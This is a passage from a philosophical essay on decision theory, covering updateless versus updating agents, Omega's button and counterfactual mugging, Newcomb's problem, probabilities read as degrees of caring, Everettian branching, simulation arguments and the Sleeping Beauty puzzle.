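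*Z* is always ½ in the case of the button, so Fallenstein uses another problem, in which Omega creates an agent only if it predicts that the agent will press a certain button. Suppose the world is worth 10 with or without the agent, pressing reduces that value by 1 and does nothing else, and Omega is again wrong 1 percent of the time. The agent then has a 99 percent chance of existing if it would press and a 1 percent chance if it wouldn't.

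| Rule | Press | Don't press | Press, with 20 subtracted from all utilities | Don't press, with 20 subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless | 9.01 | 10 | −10.99 | −10 |
| Naive Bayesian | 9 | 10 | −11 | −10 |
| Pseudo-Bayesian | 8.91 | 0.10 | −10.89 | −0.10 |

The updateless and naive Bayesian agents never press. The pseudo-Bayesian agent presses with the first set of numbers but not with the second, although both describe the same preferences between worlds. It presses when the world is worth more than zero, because it values a world without itself at zero. With the first set of numbers, it therefore brings itself into a world that would be slightly better without it.

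Updating and ceasing to care give different answers here. An agent that updates never has to assign a utility to worlds in which it doesn't exist, but an agent that has stopped caring about those worlds still does. Fallenstein says under *SUDT* that it would be very odd for this utility to affect the agent's decisions if its only purpose was to reproduce updating.

One could choose a different number, *v*, for the worth of any world without the agent. The score of a policy is then

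*v* + *Z*(π) × (naive Bayesian score of π − *v*)

But no fixed *v* makes this agree with updating in every problem. If two policies both score above *v* on the naive Bayesian rule, the agent may choose the slightly worse one because it makes the agent more likely to exist. Agreement is guaranteed if *v* equals the best available naive Bayesian score, since the best policy then scores *v* and no policy scores more. That score is 10 in this problem and 989 in the button case, so the agent would have to change how it values its own absence each time it faced new options. This makes it hard to regard *v* as part of what the agent values.

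### Could someone have these preferences?

Fallenstein grants that an agent should press the button if it really doesn't care about worlds where it doesn't exist, since pressing serves its preferences. Such an agent's true utility function is *m* × *u*, and it is following the updateless rule.

These preferences are stranger than ordinary selfishness, though. The agent cares a great deal about humanity, but only in worlds where someone exactly like itself is holding a button. In a world where Omega hands out no button, it doesn't care whether humanity flourishes or dies out. It doesn't even care about a version of itself that was identical until Omega gave it no button. Fallenstein doubts that anyone has such preferences. In the comments on *SUDT*, Fallenstein imagines being an l-zombie, a possible person whose thoughts nobody ever runs but whose answer could still affect the real world,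 and reports still caring about the real world in that position.

Caring a little less about those worlds, as Wei Dai suggested, hardly helps. If the agent multiplies the value of any world where it has no button by δ, pressing scores 494.5 + 5δ and not pressing scores 5 + 495δ, so the agent presses unless δ is above about 0.999. Even a tiny discount makes it press, because it only has to give up 1 to move itself into a world worth 1,000.

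A more reasonable preference is for an agent to want its utility in the real world and not in some other one. In *coherent care*, Abram Demski allows an agent to refuse Omega's request for this reason. The agent then learns something about what it values from the result of the coin toss. On this picture, an agent that updates on everything treats every fact as relevant to what it values, and a fully updateless agent has no uncertainty about its values. Demski says the picture is not completely worked out.

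Demski's agent doesn't have to press the button, as long as its choice doesn't affect which world it regards as real. It does at least as well by not pressing, whichever of the four worlds that is. So it can keep its $100 in the mugging because it cares only about the real world, and still get the button case right. The pseudo-Bayesian agent goes wrong because it asks whether a world would contain someone with its present experiences, and the answer can depend on its own policy.

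### Is pressing like taking one box?

Someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem may feel committed to pressing the button. In both cases, a reliable predictor has made one choice strong evidence of a wonderful outcome, and that choice requires a small sacrifice. If it makes sense to give up $1,000 because people who do so tend to be rich, it might also make sense to press the button because people who press it tend to live in a world where humanity survived.

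In Newcomb's problem, the prediction determines whether the box is full, but in the button case it determines only whether you receive a button, and humanity's fate is already settled independently. So before either game, you would want to be someone who takes one box, but you would have no reason to want to be someone who presses the button.

Newcomb's problem and the button differ when the weights don't depend on the policy. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99 percent of the time and the closed box may hold $1,000,000. Taking one box brings $1,000,000 if the prediction is right and nothing if it is wrong, an average of $990,000. Taking both brings $1,000 if the prediction is right and $1,001,000 if it is wrong, an average of $11,000. Taking one box is therefore better with the weights fixed at 0.99 for a right prediction and 0.01 for a wrong one. Pressing the button is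 worse than not pressing it under any fixed weights that give some probability to worlds where pressing does harm.

The same structure appears in a blackmail case where nobody's existence is in doubt. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, an artificial agent that invests in shares thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher sends a message asking for $100 million in only two cases: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. The researcher explains all this in the message but doesn't reveal which case is true.

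An agent that follows evidential decision theory pays when it gets the message, because given that it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and given that it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. But paying doesn't affect whether there is a scandal. An agent that would pay loses on average 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million, while an agent that would refuse loses on average only 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million. The message corresponds to the button, and paying corresponds to pressing it.

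An agent can take one box in Newcomb's problem and still refuse to pay blackmail. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) sets out the theory that Wolfgang Schwarz criticises, in which an agent asks what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different answer. The agent takes one box because a different answer would have changed the prediction, and so what was in the box. In the paper's version of the blackmail, a homeowner gets a letter asking for $1,000, and the bad news would be termites. The agent refuses to pay because a different answer would have changed whether the letter came but not whether the house had termites.

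The objection has more force against someone who takes one box on evidential grounds. She does so because it is good news about the box, and pressing the button is likewise good news about humanity. Causal decision theorists have long complained that evidential decision theory encourages "managing the news". Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* describes this as favouring acts that bring good news even when they make the world worse. Pressing the button is a clear example. A common defence of evidential decision theory is that an agent who knows herself well enough learns nothing new from her act. *Functional Decision Theory* points out that this doesn't help with the letter, because even an agent who knows she is going to pay would, given the letter, treat refusing as evidence of termites.

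### A better way to update

These results could count against the naive Bayesian rule's way of updating, not against updating in general. Fallenstein considers a repair in which the agent rules out a world only if it would not exist there under any of its possible policies. The agent then refuses to pay Omega. It rules out heads because nobody there hears the request under any policy. It also doesn't press the button. Each of the four worlds contains someone with the button under one policy or the other, so the agent rules out none of them and gets the same scores as an updateless agent.

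Fallenstein calls the repair very ad hoc, despite its attractive answers, partly because those answers can depend on which actions the agent considers. Suppose that on heads Omega would also have made its request to anyone it expected to respond by singing. An agent that counts singing among its options, even though it would never sing, can't rule out heads, so it pays the $100. If it overlooks singing, it rules out heads and keeps the money.

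Another repair is to remember that one might be a simulation. A commenter on the LessWrong post *naturalized induction* suggests that an ordinary evidential agent might refuse the blackmailer for this reason. In the button case, suppose Omega predicts your choice by simulating you with the button in your hand. Someone with your experiences then exists in all four worlds under either policy, so *m* is always 1. All three rules therefore give the same scores, and none recommends pressing.

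That works only if Omega runs such a simulation and the agent gives no extra weight to worlds where more than one person has its experiences. Suppose the agent counts the simulation and the real person separately, and assume for simplicity that Omega predicts perfectly. If the agent presses, the world where humanity survived contains both, and the world where humanity died contains only one, so survival has a probability of 2/3. If it doesn't press, survival has a probability of 1/3. If a simulated press doesn't reduce utility, pressing is worth 666 and not pressing is worth 333, so the agent presses after all.

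*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends updating on one's own existence within evidential decision theory. It also discusses when the more cautious way of updating, which only rules out worlds, leads to the policy that was best in advance. On the post's reading, the proof assumes that everyone in the agent's exact situation, and no one else, acts as the agent does, and that the agent cares as much about what they receive as about what it receives itself. The first assumption fits badly if a predictor can foresee the agent's choice without anyone having the agent's experiences, because the prediction then matches the choice without coming from anyone in the agent's situation.

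Demski's *coherent care* describes a similar restriction, which requires every agent a predictor imagines to have accurate beliefs about whether it is imaginary. An agent that updates then has the information it needs to make the right decision. But Demski notes that Omega can change such a problem just by imagining an extra situation and doing nothing about it. An updateless agent can ignore these extra situations because they don't affect the outcome of any policy.

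Other researchers have looked for beliefs that would let a causal agent do what an updateless one does. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) starts from the idea that a player in Newcomb's problem might be in the predictor's simulation. She could then take one box to cause the predictor to fill it. The paper studies ways to generalise this approach. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues study games where a player can forget what she knew. They compare choosing the best policy in advance with two approaches, one evidential and one causal, that each pair a rule for forming beliefs with a rule for acting on them.

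A causal agent doesn't need any special beliefs to refuse to press the button, since it refuses no matter what probability it gives to humanity's survival. Because it can foresee its refusal, it should also conclude from the button that humanity has almost certainly died out. It has updated fully and still cares about humanity.

Fallenstein found no better way to update than these, and concluded that trying to update in general was hopeless and that one should use the updateless rule. The causal agent shows that this conclusion is too strong for the button problem, where the trouble came from judging each policy by the odds that would hold if one followed it. But an agent that avoids the trouble as the causal agent does will also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, unless it thinks it may be the predictor's simulation.

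## Could probabilities simply measure how much each world matters?

Fallenstein's three rules treat probability and concern as separate, so we can ask when the two lead to the same choice. Wei Dai has suggested that an agent's probability for a world may simply be how much that world matters to it. If so, an agent that pays Omega because of its prior is also paying out of concern.

### Four readings of a probability

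In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai treats probabilities as weights on possible worlds, which are complete histories of how things might go. He asks what the weights mean before the agent has observed anything, and considers four answers.

| Which worlds are real | What the weights measure | Dai's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Only one | How likely each world is to be the real one | It seems arbitrary which world is real, and since most possible worlds are lifeless, we would have to be very lucky to be alive |
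| All of them | How likely one is to be in each world | Before observing anything, one has no reason to favour any world, but the weights can't all be equal |
| All, to different degrees | How real each world is | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real |
| All of them | How much one cares about each world | It seems arbitrary which worlds one cares about more |

If there are infinitely many worlds, the weights can't all be equal, because probabilities have to add up to one. Suppose there is one world for every whole number. Equal positive weights would add up to infinity, and weights of zero would add up to zero. Some of Dai's readers proposed laying the worlds out along a continuous line and spreading the weight evenly. But whether the weight is even depends on the layout. If a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, its square has a 50 percent chance of falling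 below a quarter, so the squares aren't spread evenly.

A popular way to assign unequal weights is to favour simple worlds. If a computer runs a random program whose output is the history of a world, short programs are more likely to come up than long ones, so worlds with simple laws get more weight. But the length of a program depends on the computer it is written for, and Dai asks how we could know which computer to use before observing anything. Evolution may have built useful information into our genes, but Dai answers that we can trust this information only if evolution works roughly like updating, in which case evolution needs a prior too.

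So every reading needs weights that nothing seems to justify. Dai leans towards reading them as how much we care about each world, because unjustified weights are least troubling on that reading. It is puzzling that one world should be more real than another for no reason, but we usually let people care about things for no further reason. He concedes that one could also see this reading as adding another hard problem to those we already have about values.

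Here, "concern" for a world means how much it matters to someone what happens there, whether good or bad. A commenter objected that someone who cares about living until tomorrow doesn't give zero probability to dying first, or she would be willing to step in front of a bus. But her wish to live belongs in her utility function, which makes dying a bad outcome, and it doesn't lower the weight she gives to worlds where she dies.

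### The prior as part of the agent's values

If the weights on worlds measure concern, giving Nesov's coin an even chance means caring equally about worlds where it landed heads and worlds where it landed tails. The policy of paying is still worth $4,950, but the two weights of one half in the calculation are now part of the agent's values. Dai can therefore accept the earlier objection that concern matching the coin's odds looks like a prior under another name, because on his reading the prior was already a set of concerns.

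If probabilities measure how much each world matters, the blue-sky mugging also no longer depends on finding a time when someone was unsure of the sky's colour, which was hard to do. The question becomes how much worlds with a green sky matter. The drawback is that someone who refuses to pay under a blue sky may have made no mistake, since she may just care less about those worlds.

Dai's proposal doesn't make the case with the digit of π any easier. His weights apply to possible worlds, and if the digit is odd, it is odd in every possible world. As a commenter pointed out, many things seem possible to us only because we haven't worked out that they aren't. To pay Omega in this case, an agent would have to care about what happens in an impossible world.

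On this view, updating looks like a change of values. An agent that sees tails and updates gives heads worlds zero weight, so it stops caring about everyone in them, even though those worlds are just as real as before. It resembles Christiano's creature, which wakes on Tuesday with no interest in Monday's project.

One commenter suggested another interpretation, imagining an altruist who still cares about the heads worlds after learning that she isn't in one. She is almost certain that the coin landed tails in her own world, and the commenter guessed that this probability also reflects how much she can influence each world. Her answer to an ordinary bet on the coin makes no difference in the heads worlds, so she can leave them out of the calculation even though she still cares about the people there. Her answer to Omega does affect the heads worlds, so she has to include them, and she pays.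 This fits Dai's view that updating approximates the updateless rule well in most situations.

Another commenter asked why anyone should choose between the four readings if they all lead to the same behaviour. Dai replied that they suggest different ways to look for the right prior. Someone who thinks the weights are values will look to moral philosophy. Its arguments about what to care about are weaker than arguments about what is rational, but they still have some force.

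### Caring about every successor

The philosopher Hilary Greaves had already given concern this role in quantum mechanics, in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (2003). Quantum theory assigns each possible result of a measurement a number called an amplitude. Under the *Born rule*, the probability of a result is the square of its amplitude's size. On the many-worlds interpretation, every result occurs in some branch, so it is unclear what these could be probabilities of.

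Suppose Alice is about to measure whether a particle's spin is up or down. One of her successors will see "up" and another will see "down". Some philosophers think she should feel uncertain which of them she will become. Greaves disagrees, because Alice already knows everything there is to know. She will see "up" and she will see "down", though no successor will see both.

Alice lacks a way to weigh her successors' interests against each other. Greaves follows Derek Parfit in holding that what matters in survival is the existence of future people who are connected to you in the right way. Both successors are connected to Alice in that way, so she should care about both as she would care about a single future self. A *caring measure* is the set of weights that describe how much she cares about each successor, and Greaves thinks these weights should equal the squared amplitudes.

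In Greaves's example, someone who hates olives must decide whether to sign a form before a measurement. If she signs, her spin-up successor will be force-fed olives and her spin-down successor will get chocolate. If she doesn't, neither gets anything. Suppose chocolate is worth 1 to her and olives −1, and the spin-down branch has a weight of 0.7. Signing is then worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so she signs. The calculation would be the same if she had a 70 percent chance of chocolate and a 30 percent chance of olives, but here she is certain what each successor will get.

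Greaves's argument supports caring about both results before a quantum toss, but it doesn't show that the self who then sees tails should pay Omega. Each successor is connected to the earlier Alice in the way that matters for survival, but as Greaves notes, the two successors aren't connected to each other in that way. The self who sees tails would need some other reason to care about the self who saw heads.

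### What the caring measure costs

The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace tried to prove that a rational person in a branching universe must use the Born weights. Their proof relies on *measurement neutrality*, the premise that a rational person must be indifferent between two devices that measure the same quantity on the same system, with the same payoffs for each result.

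This seems obvious if only one result will occur. Greaves concedes that it is much less obvious if one cares about every successor, because different devices can produce different numbers of them. Suppose the Born rule gives result A a weight of 2/3 and result B a weight of 1/3. One device produces a single branch for each result. Another produces two branches with A and one with B, each with a weight of 1/3. Someone who cares equally about all her successors will give those who see A 1/2 of her concern with the first device and 2/3 with the second, so she won't be indifferent between the devices. Saying that she should be indifferent assumes what the proof is meant to show.

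Greaves's answer to this person is that the number of branches isn't well defined. The boundaries between branches are approximate, and drawing them slightly differently can change the number of branches enormously while leaving their total weight the same. This argument rules out a rival to the Born rule, but it doesn't give a reason to accept measurement neutrality.

Greaves therefore proposes accepting, more or less as a basic principle, that a rational person cares about her successors in proportion to their Born weights. The lack of any plausible alternative supports this principle, as does a comparison with ordinary self-interest. If being the same person over time consists only of certain connections between earlier and later stages, it is hard to say why those connections should matter to us, but we still look after our future selves.

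Caring may also fail to explain why experiments support quantum mechanics. Physicists accept the theory partly because results occur about as often as the Born rule predicts. But if every possible series of results occurs in some branch, caring less about the branches with unusual results doesn't obviously make the results we see evidence for anything. Greaves suggests that a link between rational action and confirmation might solve this problem, but leaves open whether such a link exists. A commenter on Dai's post had the same worry about coins, which have landed heads about half the time regardless of what anyone cares about.

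One can also try to derive the Born rule from belief. In *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, Sebens and Carroll (2014) consider an observer whose world has already branched but who hasn't yet registered the result. She really is uncertain which branch she is in, and they argue she shouldn't treat all the branches as equally likely. If they are right, the Born weights can be ordinary degrees of belief.

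### Does concern for many selves have to add up?

In *Objective Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, Wilson distinguishes objections to the premises of Wallace's argument from the charge that a branching universe has nothing like the uncertainty that decision theory needs. The philosopher Huw Price makes the second charge and thinks it also applies to caring. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008), he accepts that someone who expects to branch may care about all her successors, but asks why she should multiply each one's welfare by a weight and add up the results.

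When we are uncertain which of several outcomes will occur, only one of them will be real. When all of them are real, choosing between gambles means distributing benefits among real people, and we may care how we distribute them. Suppose there are two branches of equal weight. One option gives each successor 50 units of welfare, and the other gives 100 to one successor and nothing to the other. The total is 100 either way, so someone who maximises the weighted sum is indifferent. Someone who dislikes inequality will prefer the equal split. Her values might be

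*V* = ½(*x* + *y*) − *k* × |*x* − *y*|,

where *x* and *y* are the successors' welfare, |*x* − *y*| is the gap between them and *k* measures how much she minds it. If *k* is 0.1, the equal split is worth 50 and the unequal one 40.

Price has an example in which the dislike of inequality is stronger. A parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the last. No child is worse off under the second will, but many of us would think it worse because it is unjust. Someone could feel the same about two successors. She might want the first to get $1,000 rather than $1,100 if the second gets $1,000, but $1,100 rather than $1,000 if the second gets $1,100. No sum of separate values for the two branches can represent both preferences, because such a sum would rank the first successor's amounts the same way whatever the second gets.

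Values like these can change the answer to the mugging. Suppose Omega tosses a quantum coin, so that the selves who see heads and tails are both real, and the agent ranks policies by *V*. Paying gives one self $10,000 and costs the other $100, so it is worth 4,950 − 10,100*k*, and the agent pays unless *k* is above about 0.49. With Dai's smaller prize of $101, paying is worth only 0.5 − 201*k*, so even a slight dislike of inequality (*k* above about 0.0025) makes the agent refuse, although it never updates and cares about both selves equally.

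Price also doubts that a low weight is a reason to care less about someone. He imagines losing a leg to a shark. Surgeons offer to make a mirror-image copy of his remaining leg and attach it, and he is inclined to accept. Then he learns that they will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up with none. He finds this disturbing, and would find it just as disturbing if the copy were in a branch with a very low weight. When only one outcome will be real, we can largely ignore an unlikely victim because we are confident that he won't exist, but a victim in a low-weight branch will certainly exist and suffer.

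According to Price, Greaves replied at a conference in 2007 that the successors are all "me", whereas the people in problems of distributive justice are not. Price answers that decision theory is about what the chooser wants when she chooses, and she may want things for her children as much as for her future selves. Greaves's reply has some appeal, because most of us accept a bad Monday for a better Tuesday without thinking it unfair to Monday's self. But the person who suffers on Monday usually lives to enjoy Tuesday, whereas the successor who eats the olives never gets the chocolate.

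Another reason not to add up successors' welfare is that one may want variety. *Three kinds of branching universe* (Wallace 2005), an unpublished paper that Wallace warns he may no longer endorse, discusses a suggestion from the philosopher Adam Elga. Someone would rather become a physicist than a musician, but would most like to be a physicist in some branches and a musician in others. Wallace compares this to a case much like that of Machina's mother and her treat, in which he would rather toss a coin for a square of chocolate than give it to the friend he favours. He thinks this only shows that the outcomes need a fuller description, since getting the chocolate by a fair process differs from getting it through favouritism. He adds that if someone forgot having made the choice, a successor who was a musician would switch to physics. He admits that these answers don't cover every case, such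 as choosing which of two civilisations to start on a new planet, but he finds such cases contrived.

The fuller description would keep the weighted sum, but we could no longer judge each branch by itself. "Being a physicist while another successor is a musician" would have to count as a different outcome from "being a physicist while all the others are too", so the outcome in one branch would include what happens in the others.

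### Utilities without probabilities

Judging each branch by itself relies on the *independence axiom*, which says that if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A. Dai thinks the axiom makes sense when the probabilities concern which world is actual, because what you want in the actual world shouldn't depend on what would have happened in another. He doubts that the axiom makes sense when the probabilities concern where you are within one world, because the other places are real too.

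His example involves two vaccines. Someone copies you in your sleep, and you and your copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to be immune. Suppose that only one vaccine works, that each is equally likely to work, and that you and your copy will press the same button. If you press A, there is an even chance that both of you will be immune or that neither will. If you press C, exactly one of you will be. The average number of immune people is one in both cases, but only C guarantees what you want. You therefore can't assign a value to getting vaccine A yourself without knowing what your copy gets.

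Dai raised this doubt about copies in the same world. On the reading he favours, all possible worlds are real, so the doubt seems to extend to them too. Treating probabilities as measures of how much each world matters therefore weakens the usual reason for multiplying them by utilities and adding the products.

One response is to do without probabilities altogether. A participant in a LessWrong discussion described a version of updateless decision theory that has only a utility function over combined outcomes, which specify what happens in every branch. In the mugging, the agent pays if it prefers the pair ($10,000 if heads, −$100 if tails) to the pair ($0, $0). It doesn't need a probability for heads, so it has none to update when it sees tails.

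The weighted sum is one of many ways to rank the pairs. An agent that judges a pair by its worse result will refuse, because that result is −$100 if it pays and $0 if it refuses. This freedom is also the proposal's weakness, since every policy is optimal under some utility function. To get more guidance, we have to restrict what the agent may want. Requiring that its preferences about each branch not depend on what happens in the others largely restores the weighted sum, but Price's parent and the person with the vaccines reject that requirement.

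The reply in the discussion was that the theory still needs a justification, with or without probabilities, and that the justification seems to be that an agent shouldn't turn down a change that makes things better in some respect and worse in none. Even this principle is disputable if the parent is right to turn down an extra $100 for six of the children.

### The wishful-thinking objection

If we may care about worlds in any proportion, it seems that we could choose to care only about worlds where everything turns out well. A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* made this point to Dai, arguing that the idea of a world with simple laws is not especially pleasant, since such laws allow the world to kill us. There are infinitely many possible worlds where we get what we want by default, and infinitely many where we get it by covering ourselves in red paint. The commenter asked why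 we shouldn't adopt a prior that favours those worlds.

One answer was that the commenter doesn't care only about such worlds, and can't start just because it would be convenient. We don't try to improve our lives by assigning infinite utility to everything. On Dai's view, the weights are a question for moral philosophy, but an agent that has them can still make mistakes about what serves its values.

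The commenter was then asked to imagine a conclusive argument that all possible worlds are real and that he must base his decisions on how much he cares about each. Would he put all his money into lottery tickets? The questioner suggested that if he would carry on much as before, he presumably already cared more about simple worlds. He thought this was a good point but wasn't fully satisfied. When he was younger, he had tried wishing for things and they hadn't happened, which seemed to him like evidence about which world he was in.

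The lottery question suggests that few of us have a wishful prior, but it doesn't show that having one would be wrong. Suppose a $1 ticket has one chance in ten million of winning $1 million by the usual weights, so it is worth ten cents. If someone cares a hundred times as much about the worlds where she wins, the ticket is worth about $10 to her and she should buy it. She can accept that nearly all her other selves will lose a dollar, and she has not miscalculated anything. To call her irrational, we would have to say that probabilities must depend on something besides how much she cares about each world.

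David Matolcsi shares the feeling that they do. In *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026), he imagines being told that there is a 50 percent chance that Bigfoot is in the next room. He wouldn't treat this as a matter of taste, like a preference in ice cream, because he thinks the estimate must be wrong in some important sense, though he has trouble saying what that sense is.

### Ordinary questions and strange ones

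Matolcsi first considers defining probabilities by a prior that favours simple worlds, updated on everything one has observed. This runs into the problem that troubled Dai, because on some possible computers, a program for the laws of physics plus Bigfoot in the next room is very short. The prior may also give a lot of weight to the possibility that we are in a brief simulation, in which case the chance of rain would depend on what the simulators wanted.

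He then tries betting odds. Someone who trusts a forecast of a 37 percent chance of rain should bet on rain at odds that imply 30 percent but not at odds that imply 40. This relies on Savage's assumption that the prize is worth the same whatever happens, but ten dollars will buy very little after hyperinflation.

One could bet with pleasant experiences instead, but then the odds depend on whether repeated experiences add up. Matolcsi shows this with the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which a woman wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and forgets each waking. Each time, she can choose to get a chocolate if the coin landed heads, or to get one with probability *p*. If two forgotten chocolates are twice as good as one, the random chocolates are worth ½*p* + ½ × 2*p*, or 1.5*p*. The bet on heads is worth ½, so she is indifferent when *p* is 1/3. If eating the same chocolate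 twice is no better than eating it once, what matters on tails is her chance of getting at least one, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)². She is then indifferent when

½*p* + ½[1 − (1 − *p*)²] = ½,

which makes *p* about 0.382. Her "probability" of heads has changed because of a view about the value of chocolate.

Matolcsi's best candidate for a prize is a new happy planet, so far away that nothing on Earth affects it. If you would be just as pleased for the planet to appear if hyperinflation occurs as for it to appear if a random number generator gives a result with a 10 percent chance, your probability of hyperinflation is 10 percent. This doesn't work for the question of whether you are in a simulation, because it is unclear whether the planet should appear inside or outside the simulation. It also doesn't work well for the number of alien civilisations, since another happy planet may be worth less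 in a universe that already has many.

Matolcsi concludes that probability is a useful concept for ordinary questions, such as whether it will rain, but the wrong one for questions about simulations or about which of several copies one is. For those, he would rather ask what decision we face and which option leads to a better world by our values. A commenter objected that this is a case against some definitions of probability, not against probability itself. This seems fair, because there could be a fact about whether we are in a simulation even if no bet could measure our confidence in it.

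Matolcsi still uses weights. He says that taking an umbrella helps the versions of himself in worlds where it rains and inconveniences those in worlds where it doesn't. Later in the series, he proposes adding up the consequences of a decision across all worlds, each multiplied by a measure. He thinks we need such a measure even if only one world is real, because we would still have infinitely many hypotheses about what that world is like. Price's question of why the consequences should simply add up therefore applies to Matolcsi's proposal too.

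The mugging doesn't fit neatly into either side of Matolcsi's distinction. How the coin landed is an ordinary question, but answering it doesn't settle whether to pay Omega. Matolcsi recommends asking instead which option is better by the agent's values, but to answer that, we first have to know whether those values include what happens on heads.

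## Does it matter which of several copies one might be?

Matolcsi won't put a probability on which of several copies one is, but a popular argument for paying Omega depends on such a probability. In this argument, the agent updates on everything it has seen but allows that it may be the simulation Omega is using to make its prediction. The agent doesn't have to go back to an old prior or care about people who never existed.

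### You may be the simulation

Suppose that Omega simulates you only if the coin lands heads, to find out what you would have done on tails. One mind then hears the request for $100 whichever way the coin falls, a simulated one on heads and a real one on tails. You can't tell which you are, so you give each a probability of one-half. As before, a simulated payment wins a real person $10,000 and costs nobody anything, so paying is worth

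½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950,

the same as before the toss. Even a causal agent will pay on these terms. The argument comes from Newcomb's problem, where Cooper and colleagues trace it back to Scott Aaronson in 2005 and Radford Neal in 2006. A player who thinks she is as likely to be simulated as real values taking one box at $499,500 more than taking both.

Omega can also make mistakes. Suppose it is right 75 percent of the time because, on heads, it simulates you half the time and otherwise guesses at random. You are then asked to pay as a simulation in a quarter of all cases and as a real person in half of them, so when you are asked, the probability that you are the simulation is 1/3. Paying is worth ⅓ × 10,000 − ⅔ × 100, or about $3,267 more than refusing. Before the toss, it was worth $2,450 more, which is three quarters of $3,267, because in a quarter of the cases nobody asks you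 to pay.

All these figures assume that the simulation cares how much money the person outside receives. If it values her dollars at a fraction *w* of its own, paying is worth ½ × 10,000*w* − ½ × 100, so it should pay only if *w* is above 0.01. The agent on tails had to give its other self the same weight, but the concern is easier to defend here because, if you are the simulation, the person you are helping exists.

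An agent that cares only about whichever copy it turns out to be still refuses to pay, because it gains nothing from paying, whether or not it is simulated.

Purely selfish copies can face a further problem when their choice affects how many of them there are. In the LessWrong post *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, by a user called pallas, a woman gets $10 for pressing "sim" and $9 for pressing "not sim". If she presses "sim", a computer creates 1,000 simulated copies of her. Each copy faces what looks like the same choice but gets $2 for "sim" and $1 for "not sim". Whether she is the original or a copy, "sim" gets her a dollar more, so a causal agent presses it. An evidential agent reasons that if she presses "sim", she is almost certainly a copy and can expect about $2.01, whereas if she presses "not sim", she must be the original and will get $9. She therefore presses "not sim",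 giving up a dollar so that she can think she is the original. A commenter compared this to erasing the evidence for global warming, which would make a catastrophe seem less likely without reducing the chance of one.

Paying Omega doesn't change how many copies there are, so the mugging avoids that problem. But if Omega predicts without a simulation, nobody hears the request when the coin lands heads, so anyone who hears it can be sure they are real.

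Another difficulty is that if the coin lands heads, the simulated Omega falsely tells the simulated you that it landed tails. If you trust whatever Omega tells you, you can conclude that you aren't the simulation. If you trust only what it tells real people, hearing "tails" leaves heads as likely as before. You then have a good reason to pay, but you no longer know that the coin landed tails, which is what made Nesov's case hard.

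### One waking or two

The probability of one-half was uncontroversial because one mind heard the request whether the coin landed heads or tails. Now suppose Omega runs its simulation before tossing the coin. On heads, only the simulation hears the request. On tails, both the simulation and the real person hear it, though Omega doesn't need the simulation's answer. How likely is heads when you hear the request?

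The *Sleeping Beauty* puzzle, which the philosopher Adam Elga discussed in 2000 and Matolcsi used for his chocolate bet, has the same structure. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and wakes on Monday. If a coin toss landed tails, she wakes again on Tuesday, having forgotten Monday. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. What probability should she give to heads?

*Halfers* answer 1/2. Beauty gave heads that probability on Sunday, and since she was certain to wake at least once, she learns nothing new when she wakes. *Thirders* answer 1/3. If someone ran the experiment 1,000 times, Beauty would wake about 500 times after heads and 1,000 times after tails, so about a third of her wakings would follow heads. Halfers can reply that the coin would land heads in about half of the experiments. As Armstrong points out, the frequencies don't show who is right, because the dispute is over whether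 to count wakings or tosses.

Each answer has a drawback. Suppose Beauty learns that it is Monday. A halfer who split her tails probability equally between the two days gave Monday a probability of 3/4, so ordinary updating now raises her probability of heads to 2/3. That is odd, because the experimenters could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, and she would then give a two-thirds chance of heads to a fair coin that hasn't been tossed yet. *Double halfers* keep heads at 1/2 even after learning the day, which breaks the ordinary rule for updating. Thirders get the sensible answer of 1/2 on Monday. But if tails brought a million wakings instead of two, a thirder would be almost certain of tails as soon as she woke, even though she would have seen the same things if the coin had landed heads.

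### Pricing a ticket without a probability

Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory* tries to settle what Beauty should do without settling what she should believe. Each time she wakes, someone offers her a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday she can see that she will buy it either at every waking or at none, since she can't tell them apart. If she adds up the gains of her two wakings on tails, a policy of buying at price *x* is worth

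½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = 1 − 1.5*x*,

so she should buy at any price below 2/3. If she treats her wakings as different people and cares about their average gain, the policy is worth

½(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = ½ − *x*,

and she should pay no more than 1/2. She bets like a thirder if she adds and like a halfer if she averages. The calculation uses only the even chance of the coin and what she cares about.

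To get from Sunday's plan to her choice on waking, Armstrong assumes that an agent can commit its later selves to a decision if they remember the commitment and share its preferences. In some versions there is no Sunday self, because a machine creates one copy on heads and two on tails. He then adds the principle that it doesn't matter how a problem arose if the agents, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same. To support this, he imagines giving Beauty another drug that makes her forget everything before Monday except what she needs to know about the bet. She would have no reason to pay to get those memories back for long enough to decide about the ticket. (His selfish agents, who appeared earlier, need a further principle.)

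The step from the Sunday plan to the waking choice resembles the assumption that an agent should do what its earlier self would have wanted, so someone who refuses to pay Omega needn't accept it. Armstrong describes his theory as the anthropic version of updateless decision theory. He recommends it for the gains it brings, without claiming it is ideal.

The averaging agent has a difficulty of its own. Suppose it also averages over *n* other people who have nothing to do with the bet. On tails the average gain is 2(1 − *x*)/(*n* + 2), and on heads the average loss is *x*/(*n* + 1). The highest price it will pay is then

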